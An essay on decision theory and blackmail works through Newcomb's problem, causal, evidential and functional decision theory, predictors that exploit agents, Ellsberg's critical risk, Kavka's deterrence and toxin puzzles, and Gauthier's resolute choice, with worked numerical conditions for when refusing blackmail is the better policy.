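# When a policy should accept local costs to avoid exploitation by a predictor

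## Predictors, policies and local costs

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain of the outcome. In most textbook problems, the uncertainty comes from chance events, such as the weather, a coin toss or an illness. In a smaller group of problems, the agent faces someone who predicts what it will do and acts on the prediction. The best policy for these problems may include an action that, considered alone, only brings a loss.

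A woman with a firm reputation for never paying blackmailers receives a letter from a man who knows a secret that would end her career. He will keep it for a single payment of $1. She is certain that nothing like this will happen to her again, so refusing would deter nobody, though her reputation for refusing is probably why no such letter came earlier. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a case of this kind in *On Functional Decision Theory* and thinks she should obviously pay. He was criticizing *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), which defends a theory (FDT) on which she should refuse, because one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever anyone runs or models it.

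A *predictor* is anyone who forecasts an agent's choice better than chance and acts on the forecast. The blackmailer is a predictor if he picks his victims by judging who will pay. He misjudged this woman, but even a very good predictor is sometimes wrong. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation it might observe. The rule need not be written down, so a habit of giving in is a policy, as is a vow never to give in. A *locally costly action* is worse than an available alternative, taking the situation as given. For example, refusing is worse than paying once the blackmail letter has arrived. *Exploitation* is gain that another party makes at the agent's expense because it can forecast the agent's choice. A blackmailer who writes only to people who will pay exploits them, but a grocer who makes money by forecasting what his customers will buy does not, since they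 get what they wanted.

Predictors can be ordinary. In a communication printed in Martin Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who tests a theory of human psychology and measures people's brains before forecasting their choices. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) points to programs that play rock-paper-scissors against people and forecast their next move from past ones. One of these programs had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost. If the agent is a computer program that makes no random choices, anyone with its source code can work out what it will do, so the forecast can be perfect.

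### Newcomb's problem

The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if one performs the act. The usual rule of rational choice is to pick the act with the highest expected utility.

The words "if one performs the act" matter because the probability of an outcome can depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He has forgotten that studying makes a pass more likely. Suppose a pass has a utility of 10, the effort of studying has a utility of −1, and studying raises his chance of passing from 30% to 80%. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 = 3. Everyone agrees that the student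 is wrong, but disagreement starts when an act is a sign of a good outcome and does nothing to bring it about.

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. The agent knows these rules and the predictor's record.

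| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. The agent's choice cannot now affect what is in the opaque box, so the probability *p* that the agent assigns to the million being there is the same for both acts. One-boxing then has an expected value of $1,000,000 × *p*, and two-boxing has exactly $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. A causal decision theorist therefore takes both boxes. Nozick remarked to Gardner's readers that someone who accepts this argument fully expects to go home with only $1,000 and still thinks it best to take both.

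*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected outcome, given that one performs it. If one takes a single box, the predictor has very probably put $1,000,000 in it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares use, one-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while two-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing, even though this means forgoing the $1,000 in the other box.

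The argument for taking one box requires much less accuracy than this. If the predictor is right with probability *a*, whichever choice the agent makes, the expected payoff is $1,000,000 × *a* for one-boxing and $1,000 × *a* + $1,001,000 × (1 − *a*) for two-boxing. The two are equal at *a* = 0.5005. This threshold is so low because the uncertain prize is a thousand times the certain one. If the prizes were closer in size, the predictor would have to be more accurate. Many of the people who wrote to Gardner about the problem did this calculation and concluded that they would take one box even if the predictor were barely better than a coin toss. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. The remaining writers suggested ways of cheating or argued that the problem could not arise.

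Nozick doubted that a correlation, however strong, could settle the matter. He described a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene that causes it also inclines its carriers toward scholarship. The other did not have the gene. The son would somewhat rather be an academic than a professional baseball player. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should choose baseball because that choice would be a sign that his father was the man without the gene. The son's choice is evidence about who his father is, but it can't change that fact.

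Yudkowsky and Soares think the predictor is unlike the gene. They discuss a parallel case in which a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, and agree that a person in that position may as well smoke. But a predictor uses a model of how the agent decides, and a lesion contains no such model. They conclude that the forecast depends on the decision in a way that the disease does not, although no causal influence runs backwards in time. Causal decision theorists reply that the money is already either in the box or not, whatever method the predictor used.

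One-boxers also argue from results, asking why two-boxers don't end up rich if their choice is the rational one. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), the philosopher David Lewis replied on behalf of two-boxers that they never had the chance of a million. The predictor had reserved the riches for people who choose irrationally, so the opaque box was already empty when the two-boxers chose. Lewis did not claim victory, though. On the evidential view, a choice is rational if the agent can foresee that it will go with a much larger reward, so an evidential decision theorist can never agree that a predictor has openly rewarded irrationality. Each side's account is consistent in its own terms, and Lewis called the result a standoff.

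### The policy and the act

Part of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. Schwarz reports in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that his undergraduates divided over the problem as people usually do, but that few of the one-boxers were reasoning as evidential decision theorists. Many of them accepted that their argument also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent. Evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes in that case, because an agent who can see the money learns nothing about it from her own choice. The students were persuaded by the thought that *being committed* to one box makes the predictor likely to fill it.

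That thought bears on which policy is best to have. Whether it is rational to follow the policy in a case where doing so is harmful is a separate question, and answering one doesn't settle the other. The woman with the letter may always have had the best possible policy towards blackmailers and still have good reason to pay the dollar now. Nor does the fact that refusing would ruin her today prove that she was wrong to be a person who refuses.

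Schwarz compares choosing a policy to the job of an engineer building an agent to do as well as possible over its lifetime. The engineer can consider the threats the agent would avoid because blackmailers expect it to refuse, but for the woman with the letter, as Schwarz puts it, "not being blackmailed isn't on the table". He grants that the engineer might have reason to build an agent that refuses, but denies that this makes the refusal rational.

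Causal decision theorists can say the same about the boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which one-boxing is irrational, but it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box if one can do so before the prediction is made. A two-boxer may then have to admit that she prepared badly, but her act can still be rational if one judges it by the circumstances she is now in and not by her earlier mistakes. Schwarz considers it uncontroversial that anyone who can bind herself in advance to taking one box should do so, but he describes binding as turning one's later self into an automaton that executes a plan. Such an agent takes one box without deciding to do so at the moment of choice.

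Yudkowsky and Soares reject the separation between whether a policy is good to have and whether the act it requires is rational. If an agent would benefit from having bound herself to an act, they hold, a good theory of choice should let her act that way without being bound. An agent who follows their theory does what the best disposition would have her do. This is a stronger claim than that the policy is good to have, which one can argue for by adding up gains and losses. Showing that the costly act is also rational takes a further premise about what rational choice is, and Schwarz rejects that premise.

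Which policy is best depends on which predictors exist. Schwarz illustrates this with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but a demon has tried to detect what the agent would do in the original problem, and she puts the million in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes there. Everybody takes both boxes in the new case, because the contents don't depend on a prediction of what they do in it. Someone who would take both boxes in the original problem therefore collects $1,001,000, and someone who would take only one collects $1,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think this demon is more far-fetched than Newcomb's predictor, which seems fair as a comparison of the two puzzles. Blackmail is different because a blackmailer has an ordinary motive for preferring victims who pay, whereas it is hard to think of a motive for the demon.

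### Mixed policies and backward induction

An agent who doesn't want to be predictable can use a *mixed policy*, which assigns probabilities to acts and picks one at random. In rock-paper-scissors, a player might roll a die before each round and play rock on a 1 or 2, paper on a 3 or 4, and scissors on a 5 or 6. Whatever the program with 2.2 million rounds behind it plays against her, it will win, lose and draw about equally often over the long run. Knowing her policy in full would not help its programmers, because the policy does not determine how the die will fall. In return for this protection, she gives up any attempt to profit from an opponent's habits.

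Random choice has limits, because a predictor may foresee that the agent will roll a die and respond accordingly. In the version of Newcomb's problem that Nozick gave to Gardner, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if he expects the agent to choose by a random event. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe more generally that the decision to toss a coin should be as predictable as any other decision, even when the outcome of the toss is not.

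*Backward induction* is reasoning from the last stage of a problem to the first, removing options at each step. For games in which the players move in turn, Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, describe finding the best choice at each of the last moves, treating those choices as given, and then repeating the process one move earlier. Suppose two housemates take weekly turns cleaning the kitchen, with four weeks left on the lease, and each cleans only so that the other will go on cleaning. Whoever has the fourth week will not clean, because there are no later turns to influence. The other housemate can foresee this in the third week, so he has no reason to clean then either. The same reasoning applies to the second week and then to the first, so neither of them cleans at all, though both would have preferred four weeks of taking turns.

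Each step in such a chain relies on the step after it. In the first week, the housemate must be confident about what the other will do in the second, and so about what the other will then expect of him in the third. Any real doubt that the last person will shirk weakens every earlier step. Applied to blackmail, the method first rules out the victim's refusal, because refusing is locally costly, so the blackmailer's demand looks safe to make. The prisoner in the unexpected hanging puzzle reasons the same way. He rules out the last day, because a hanging then could not surprise him, then the day before it, and so on until no day remains, so he is surprised when the hangman comes on a Wednesday.

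## How a blackmailer profits from an agent who is expected to pay

A blackmailer who considers how his victim would respond to a threat concludes that she will pay whenever paying costs her less than the harm he threatens. If she refuses, he gains nothing and may have to carry out a threat that also hurts him. His profit therefore depends on identifying who would pay.

### Counterfactual Blackmail

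Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe the blackmail of an artificial agent that has grown rich by trading on the stock market. A researcher known for his honesty and for predicting how such systems behave obtains the agent's source code. For simplicity, Soares and Fallenstein assume that he predicts perfectly once he has the code. He has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and only a transfer of $100 million from the agent to the researcher within that time can stop it. The researcher is very risk-averse, so he will release the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay.

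The blackmailer reads the agent's code to predict whether it would pay if it learned that the virus was out. If it would pay, he releases the virus, sends the agent proof, and collects $100 million. If it would refuse, he neither releases the virus nor contacts the agent.

Once the message arrives, the agent loses $100 million if it pays and at least $150 million if it doesn't. Nothing it does now can change the researcher's forecast or undo the release of the virus, so an agent that follows CDT pays and saves at least $50 million. The researcher released the virus because he predicted that the agent would pay.

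| | Researcher forecasts payment and releases the virus | Researcher forecasts refusal and does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would pay | Agent loses $100 million, researcher gains $100 million | Nobody gains or loses |
| Agent would refuse | Both lose $150 million | Nobody gains or loses |

A perfect predictor's forecast always matches what the agent does, so only the top left and bottom right entries can occur. An agent that would pay therefore loses $100 million, while one that would refuse loses nothing. The case for paying is that refusing is locally costly, since in the left-hand column it loses $150 million instead of $100 million. But an agent that would refuse never bears that extra $50 million loss, because it never receives the message.

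Soares and Fallenstein observe that CDT itself favours refusal if the choice is made early enough. A causal decision theorist designing an agent for this scenario would build one that refuses, since the design affects the forecast. But she would pay if she were in the agent's place and the virus were already out. Schwarz would say that both choices are right. In a variant called Retro Blackmail, the researcher bases his forecast on a copy of the agent's original code, so a CDT agent still pays even if it had a chance to rewrite itself before he decided.

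### When a threat is worth making

A less cautious researcher, who cared only about his average gain, would release the virus on a less certain forecast. If he thinks the agent will pay with probability *q*, his expected gain from releasing it, in millions of dollars, is 100*q* − 150(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is greater than 150/250, or 0.6. In general, a blackmailer who would gain *d* from a payment and lose *c* from a refusal expects to profit only if *q* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *d*).

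In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Mechanical Blackmail, the figures are much less favourable to the blackmailer. She has information that incriminates both her and the agent, and publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She also has a program that, once started, will publish the information unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop it. By the same calculation, she should start it only if she is more than 99.9% sure of payment, since one refusal would wipe out the proceeds of a thousand successes. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* lists a high ratio of possible gain to possible loss among the conditions that extortion needs to work well, and here the ratio is only 1 to 1,000.

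The more a refusal would cost a blackmailer, the more confident she must be that her victim will pay. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that costs her $500 and destroys all of Bob's money, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. If she is bound to press it when Bob refuses, the threat is worth making as long as the chance that he pays is above 500/1,500, or one third. Suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. A refusal then costs Alice $2,500, so the chance of payment must be above 2,500/3,500, or about 71%. Bob's button protects him only if Alice expects him to press it, even though by then his $10,000 would be gone and pressing it would cost him another $1,000 and recover nothing. Carrying out the counterthreat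 is locally costly, and the prospect of it deters Alice for the same reason that a refusal deters the researcher.

### When refusing is the better policy

From the agent's side, the two policies differ in how often they attract threats and in what each threat costs. Let *t* be the chance of receiving a threat if one's policy is to pay, and *f* the chance if one's policy is to refuse. Let *d* be the demand and *h* the harm that follows a refusal. Suppose for now that a payment ends the matter and that the blackmailer always carries out a threat when the victim refuses. Paying then costs *t* × *d* on average, refusing costs *f* × *h*, and refusing is the better policy when

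*f* × *h* < *t* × *d*.

Dividing both sides by *t* × *h* gives *f*/*t* < *d*/*h*. The better policy therefore depends on how often refusers are threatened relative to payers, and on how much paying costs relative to the harm, rather than on the number of threats alone. In Counterfactual Blackmail, *d*/*h* is 100/150, so refusing is better if the refuser receives threats less than two thirds as often as the payer. With a perfect predictor, *t* is 1 and *f* is 0, so refusing is clearly better.

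Suppose instead that the researcher is right with probability *a* about either kind of agent, and that he releases the virus whenever he forecasts payment. Then *t* = *a* and *f* = 1 − *a*, and the condition becomes (1 − *a*) × *h* < *a* × *d*, or *a* > *h*/(*h* + *d*). For the stock-trading agent this is again 150/250, or 0.6. At 90% accuracy, which Soares and Fallenstein use elsewhere as an example of imperfect prediction, an agent that would pay loses $90 million on average and an agent that would refuse loses $15 million. At 50%, no better than a coin toss, the average losses are $50 million and $75 million, so paying is the better policy.

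The confidence a blackmailer needs and the accuracy at which refusing starts to be worthwhile are both 0.6 because the virus costs both sides the same. Suppose there are equal numbers of agents that would pay and agents that would refuse. The researcher's takings are then proportional to *t* × *d*, and his losses to *f* × *c*. If *c* equals *h*, he makes a profit exactly when refusing is the better policy for the agents. A blackmailer who shares the harm equally with his victims must be careful about whom he threatens, which protects the people who refuse. If the virus cost him only $50 million, he would need a chance of payment above one third, while the agents' threshold would stay at 0.6. He could then profit from forecasts that were right half the time, even though refusing would not be worthwhile for the agents at that accuracy.

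The values of *t* and *f* depend on how many people refuse as well as on accuracy, because a sensible blackmailer considers both. Suppose a researcher looks at 100 agents, his forecasts are right 80% of the time, and he needs a 60% chance of payment.

Suppose a blackmailer can threaten any of 100 agents, and he correctly forecasts 80% of payers and 80% of refusers. If 50 of the agents would pay, he expects payment from 40 of them and from 10 refusers. Since 80% of the agents he expects to pay would do so, he threatens them and leaves everyone else alone. If 90 would pay, he expects refusal from 18 payers and 8 refusers. Even in this group 69% would pay, so he does best to ignore his forecast and threaten everybody, and even an agent that would refuse gets threatened. If only 10 would pay, he expects payment from 8 payers and 18 refusers. Only 31% of this group would pay, so he threatens nobody.

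How well a refuser does therefore depends partly on what other people do. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that threats are pointless in a population whose members never give in, and the figures above suggest that this can hold even if some members do. The figures also show why it is so convenient to assume perfect prediction. A perfect predictor can learn everything he needs from the agent's code, so he has no use for information about the population.

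### Small demands and ruinous harms

The condition is easy to meet when the demand is nearly as large as the threatened harm, but very hard to meet when the demand is far smaller, as when the man wanted $1 from the woman with a secret. If losing her career would cost her $1,000,000, then *d*/*h* is one millionth, and refusing is the better policy only if refusers receive such letters less than a millionth as often as payers do.

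| Case | Demand | Harm | Refusing is better if *f* is below | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | 67% of *t* | 60% |
| Alice and Bob, one button | $1,000 | $10,000 | 10% of *t* | 90.9% |
| Mechanical Blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% of *t* | 99.9% |
| The $1 letter | $1 | $1,000,000 | 0.0001% of *t* | 99.9999% |

Yudkowsky and Soares work through the imperfect version of Mechanical Blackmail. They suppose that everyone who would pay receives the threat, and that the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability 0.09%. Someone who pays loses $1,000. Someone who refuses loses $1,000,000 0.09% of the time, or $900 on average. An agent who follows FDT therefore refuses, even with the letter in her hand and knowing that the blackmailer has misjudged her. They add that she would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%,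 which must be a slip for 0.11%, because refusing would cost only $110 on average at 0.011% but $1,100 at 0.11%. FDT therefore does recommend paying the blackmailer in this example if the error rate is above one in a thousand.

For the $1 letter, the corresponding error rate is one in a million, which any human judge of character is very unlikely to achieve. If blackmailers mistook one refuser in 10,000 for a payer, a policy of refusing would cost $100 on average, to save at most $1. This blackmailer also has less reason to be careful than the one in Mechanical Blackmail. If exposing the woman would cost him nothing, *c* is zero, and any chance of payment makes the letter worth sending. So on these figures paying is both the better policy and the better act, and someone who judges acts by policies could agree with Schwarz that she should pay.

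That verdict depends on his stipulation that she will never face such a demand again. If paying invites further demands, *d* should be the total she expects to pay. If each payment leads to another demand with probability *r*, the expected number of payments is 1/(1 − *r*), so a 90% chance of a further demand raises the expected cost of the $1 letter to $10. A dollar a week for twenty years comes to $1,040, which would make refusal the better policy if refusers were threatened at most about a thousandth as often as payers. Repeated demands at a constant price therefore add little to the case for refusing. The greater danger is that the price will rise, because the blackmailer now knows that she would rather pay than lose her career, and the reasoning that led her to pay the first dollar would lead her to pay almost any sum below $1,000,000.

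Other people may learn of the payment too. As *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes, a victim who gives in to a demand for $10,000 can lose far more than $10,000 if this encourages others to threaten her. The law-review essay *Is Resistance Futile?* describes the same uncertainty for a law firm facing a punitive executive order and for a university that may lose federal funds. The losses from giving in to the first demands may be clear, but nobody can say whether more will follow.

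A payment may not even protect the victim. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) studies a threatener who cannot commit himself to anything, including leaving the victim alone once she has paid. If he would benefit from carrying out the threat, say because a newspaper would buy the secret, and the number of periods is fixed, then in equilibrium the victim pays nothing and he carries out the threat. This follows by backward induction. In the last period he will sell the secret whether or not she pays, so she has no reason to pay then. He therefore gains nothing by waiting for the last period, and a payment in the period before it would not stop him either. The same argument applies to each earlier period. In the $1 case, such a victim would lose $1,000,001 if she paid and $1,000,000 if she refused.

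### What a forecast adds to earlier accounts of threats

Economists were analysing blackmail before Nozick introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes adversaries who watch and interpret one another, each "acting with a view to the expectations that he creates". Its examples include wage and tariff negotiations, out-of-court settlements, and an estate agent dealing with a customer. These people all predict one another without reading source code, and they know that others are predicting them.

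Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he had given in March 1959, set out blackmail as a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts the result or punishes. Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, retells the lecture's opening example. In December 1958 an elderly woman handed a New York bank teller a note saying that the glass in front of her held acid, that she would throw it in his face unless he filled a bag with banknotes, and that she had two men in the bank. He gave her $3,420. (She dropped the bag on the pavement outside, and ran off when somebody tried to return it to her.)

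The teller had to judge how likely she was to do it. According to Ellsberg, every victim has a *critical risk*, a probability of punishment above which he should comply and below which he should resist. In Casselman's illustration, the victim loses nothing if he resists successfully, 20 if he complies, and 100 if he resists unsuccessfully. His expected loss from resisting is 100 times the probability of punishment, so the critical risk is 20/100, or one fifth. In the notation used here it is *d*/*h*, the same ratio as in the condition for refusing.

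Ellsberg's victim compares that ratio with a different quantity, though. He already has the note in front of him, and he wants to know the probability *p* that the threatener will punish him if he resists. Someone choosing a policy also has to consider how often each policy brings a note in the first place. Putting both together, refusing is the better policy when

*f* × *p* × *h* < *t* × *d*.

If blackmailers cannot tell refusers from payers, *f* equals *t* and the inequality reduces to Ellsberg's test, *p* < *d*/*h*. If they carry out every refused threat, *p* is 1 and it reduces to the earlier condition. Suppose the teller thinks there is an even chance of the acid. Once he has the note, he should comply, because he loses 50 on average by resisting and 20 by complying. But a policy of resisting would be better for him if it brought him fewer than 40% as many such notes as a policy of complying.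 A thief in a hurry is unlikely to know which tellers resist, so the teller probably has no such advantage. The stock-trading agent has a very large one, because the researcher has its source code.

Ellsberg also used critical risk to study nuclear deterrence, where a policy's effect on other people's forecasts matters as much as its direct effect. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) defined the Soviet critical risk as the probability of an American first strike at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between striking and waiting. Ellsberg considered a proposal to put fixed, unprotected missiles in Europe. More missiles would make a Soviet attack slightly less attractive, but because such missiles are easy to destroy, they are mainly useful to the side that fires first. Soviet leaders would therefore have more reason to expect an American strike, and their critical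 risk would fall. Submarine missiles, which are hard to destroy, would raise it.

Much of Ellsberg's work on blackmail concerns how hard it is for the threatener to be believed. Once the victim has refused, carrying out the threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, so a victim who thinks him rational may expect him to walk away. Shavell and Spier reach the same conclusion formally, showing that a threat extracts no money if the threatener cannot bind himself and would lose by carrying it out. Ellsberg listed several remedies. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do, or appear (or be) irrational. Anger may help too. *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) models punishers whose anger depends on what they had expected, and finds that in this model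 stating a threat can itself create a credible commitment to carry it out. The paper reports that evidence from its experiment, in which only some participants could send messages, supports the theory.

The virus and the publishing program both bind the researcher irrevocably. Once he has released the virus, he can't back down, so the agent has no reason to doubt his nerve. But binding himself also means that he loses $150 million if the agent refuses, whereas a blackmailer who can still back down loses little. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* point out that whoever makes a threat loses by it when it fails. The forecast lets the researcher avoid this risk by binding himself only in front of agents that will pay, so his threats never fail. It also means that an agent can defeat him by being one that refuses, even if it believes he would carry out his threat.

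This defence works only if the blackmailer can see it. An agent that refuses but keeps its code secret looks the same to him as one that pays, so *f* rises towards *t* and the benefit of refusing disappears. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that, when only one party can predict the other, the worse predictor has the advantage, because the better predictor can verify the other's commitments. The stock-trading agent is the worse predictor in its case.

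When each side can read the other's code, the outcome is harder to determine. The blackmailer might leave the victim alone because he foresees that she would refuse. But he might equally well commit to carrying out the threat, and the victim might foresee this and give in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution to this case. Soares and Fallenstein avoid this problem by making their researcher too cautious to act unless he forecasts payment. If he released the virus regardless of his forecast, an agent who refused to pay would lose $150 million.

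## Binding oneself before the threat is made

A victim who wants a blackmailer to expect a refusal has to act before his letter arrives, because afterwards paying will be better for her than refusing. She can make herself unable to pay, resolve not to pay, or become someone who would rather suffer the harm than pay.

### Putting payment out of reach

A *commitment* is a step taken in advance that removes or penalises a later option. Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain power over an opponent by binding himself in this way. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Kavka credits Schelling and other conflict theorists with noticing that having fewer options, knowing less, or being irrational may help someone deter another person.

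Suppose that before the researcher reads its code, the stock-trading agent signs a contract to forfeit $60 million if it ever pays a blackmailer. Once the virus is out, paying costs it $160 million and refusing costs it $150 million, so even an agent that follows CDT refuses. In general, the penalty has to be larger than *h* − *d*, the harm minus the demand, which is $50 million for the stock-trading agent. The woman with the $1 letter would need a penalty of more than $999,999, which is nearly as bad as the ruin she fears.

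The agent can also hand the decision to someone else. Kavka writes that conflict theorists have considered giving control of retaliation to people known to be eager to punish the offence, or to machines that punish it automatically. A rich family afraid of kidnappers could similarly leave its money with a trustee who would never release it for a ransom.

Such arrangements may cost little to set up, and nothing more if nobody tests them. But if the blackmailer misjudges the agent and releases the virus anyway, the agent loses $150 million and can't change its mind. Other people can check the contract, but it also binds the agent in cases nobody foresaw when signing it, including some in which the agent badly needs to pay.

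A commitment won't deter a blackmailer who hasn't heard of it or who expects the other party to waive the penalty. It also won't help an agent that signs the contract after the virus is out, and will only make its escape more expensive.

### Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence

Often an agent has no contract to sign and can rely only on her own intentions. Kavka's main example is a nuclear power that believes only the threat of retaliation will keep its rival from attacking. It is confident that the threat will work if it really intends to retaliate, but it fears that leaks or espionage would expose a bluff. It also recognises that, if the rival attacked anyway, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because doing so would kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race. Retaliation resembles a refusal to pay blackmail, since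 the rival's expectation of it may prevent the attack, although carrying it out would only do harm.

Kavka argues that it can be right to form the intention to retaliate even though retaliating would be wrong. The intention will very probably prevent a catastrophe, and there is only a small risk of having to act on it. He assumes that consequences should decide the matter when so much is at stake. His conclusion contradicts a principle most moral philosophers have taken for granted, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Kavka replies that we usually judge an intention by the act it leads to, but a deterrent intention has its effect on other people, and if it succeeds, the act never takes place.

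A rational and morally good agent cannot form this intention, however. She would fail to be good if she didn't treat the conclusive reasons against retaliating as conclusive, and fail to be rational if she did but was disposed to retaliate anyway. Kavka calls such an agent "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". A vengeful person, who wants to punish the attacker however much it harms others, can form the intention, so bad people can sometimes do the right thing when good people cannot.

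Kavka concludes that a good person may have a duty to try to corrupt herself. She might enter a re-education programme hoping to come out caring more about retribution than about innocent lives. By the same argument, a government that already has the necessary vices may have a duty not to reform.

The natural objection is that she should bluff. Kavka concedes that bluffing is generally promising, and that real cases of the kind he describes are therefore few. He adds that she can bluff while trying to form the intention, in case the attempt fails. Neither reply is needed when the other side has the agent's source code, because a bluff cannot work then.

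### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) raises the same difficulty without a threat or a moral question. A billionaire offers a woman $1 million if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but have no lasting effects. If a brain scanner detects the intention, the money will be in her account by morning, and she is then free not to drink.

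At first she plans to take the money and not drink the toxin. But if that is still her plan at midnight, she doesn't intend to drink it. Forming the intention now and changing her mind in the morning doesn't work either, because someone who plans to change her mind doesn't have the intention. Her son suggests external commitments, such as signing away all her assets to the political party she likes least if she fails to drink, or hiring a hitman to kill her in that case. Her daughter, a lawyer, finds that the billionaire's contract forbids all such arrangements, as well as hypnosis and deliberate forgetting.

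By now she would gladly put up with a day's illness for the money, yet she can't form the intention that would earn it. Kavka argues that an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting. The money gives her a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink, because by the afternoon it will already be in her account or not. He compares intention to belief, since nobody can come to believe that the moon is made of cheese just because someone offers to pay them for it.

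The puzzle remains even if the scanner is imperfect. Wapner (2024) considers an unreliable scanner and cites estimates that present lie detection is right 70 to 80% of the time. Suppose the scanner is right 75% of the time, whether or not the woman is sincere. If she says she will drink, she can expect $750,000 on average if she means it and $250,000 if she doesn't, so the intention is still worth $500,000 to her.

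### Gauthier's case for keeping to the plan

The philosopher David Gauthier thinks that she should drink the toxin and that, once she sees this, she can intend to. His argument in *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) begins with two farmers, an example adapted from Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both would gain from harvesting together, but the neighbour will help him only if she expects help in return, and she is a good judge of sincerity. He is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once she has helped him he will gain nothing by helping her. If he always chooses the act with the best consequences from then on, he knows that he won't return her help and can't sincerely say that he will, so they harvest alone and both are worse off.

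Gauthier concludes that a person who wants her life to go as well as possible defeats that aim by deliberating in this way. He proposes to judge ways of deliberating by their whole effect on her life, including the options they open up, and to call an act rational if the best way of deliberating recommends it. When a commitment comes due, she should ask whether keeping it leaves her better off than if she had never made it. The farmer who returns his neighbour's help is better off than if he had harvested alone, so he should return it. The woman with the toxin will have a million dollars and a day's illness, which she prefers to having neither, so she should drink it.

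He adds that she would think it worth spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth set to release the toxin in the morning, if that were the only way to convince the billionaire. Making up her mind to drink would get her the same money without the unpleasant night.

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen contrasts a *sophisticated* chooser, who adopts only plans she predicts she will later want to follow, with a *resolute* chooser, who adopts the best plan and later follows it because she adopted it. A sophisticated chooser who is offered the toxin gives up on the million because she foresees that she won't drink, while a resolute chooser plans to drink and does.

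This reasoning works less well for threats. In the 1980s, Gauthier defended carrying out a threat that had failed to deter, if making it had been rational. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) describes Gauthier's starting point as the claim that an intention is rational if having it maximises the agent's expected utility. Brams and Kilgour objected that Gauthier's calculations make sense only if some precommitment guarantees retaliation. The agent would then be relying on an external commitment rather than on resolve.

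Gauthier later withdrew this defence for a different reason. A farmer who has kept a promise usually has what he hoped to gain from making it. But someone whose threat has failed has gained nothing, and carrying it out leaves her worse off than if she had never made it. By Gauthier's test, she should back down. If she knows this beforehand, she can't make the threat sincerely.

Gauthier tries to justify some threats by treating them as part of a policy. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. Retaliating may cost it money this time, but the firm can still be better off than if it had never had the policy. He excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring disaster on the person who carried them out. No benefits from the rest of the policy could make up for that disaster, so a rational agent can't sincerely make such a threat, even if it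 would very probably work.

The same test applies to refusing blackmail. Suppose the stock-trading agent's policy of refusing has already spared it three demands for $100 million each, and a fourth blackmailer misjudges it. If it refuses him, it will have lost $150 million, whereas without the policy it would have lost $400 million by paying all four, so it should refuse. But if this is the only demand it will ever face, refusing costs $150 million and having no such policy would have cost $100 million, so it should pay. Gauthier's revised theory therefore seems to offer no defence against a single demand, which is the case Soares and Fallenstein describe.

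### Can the act be rational because the plan was?

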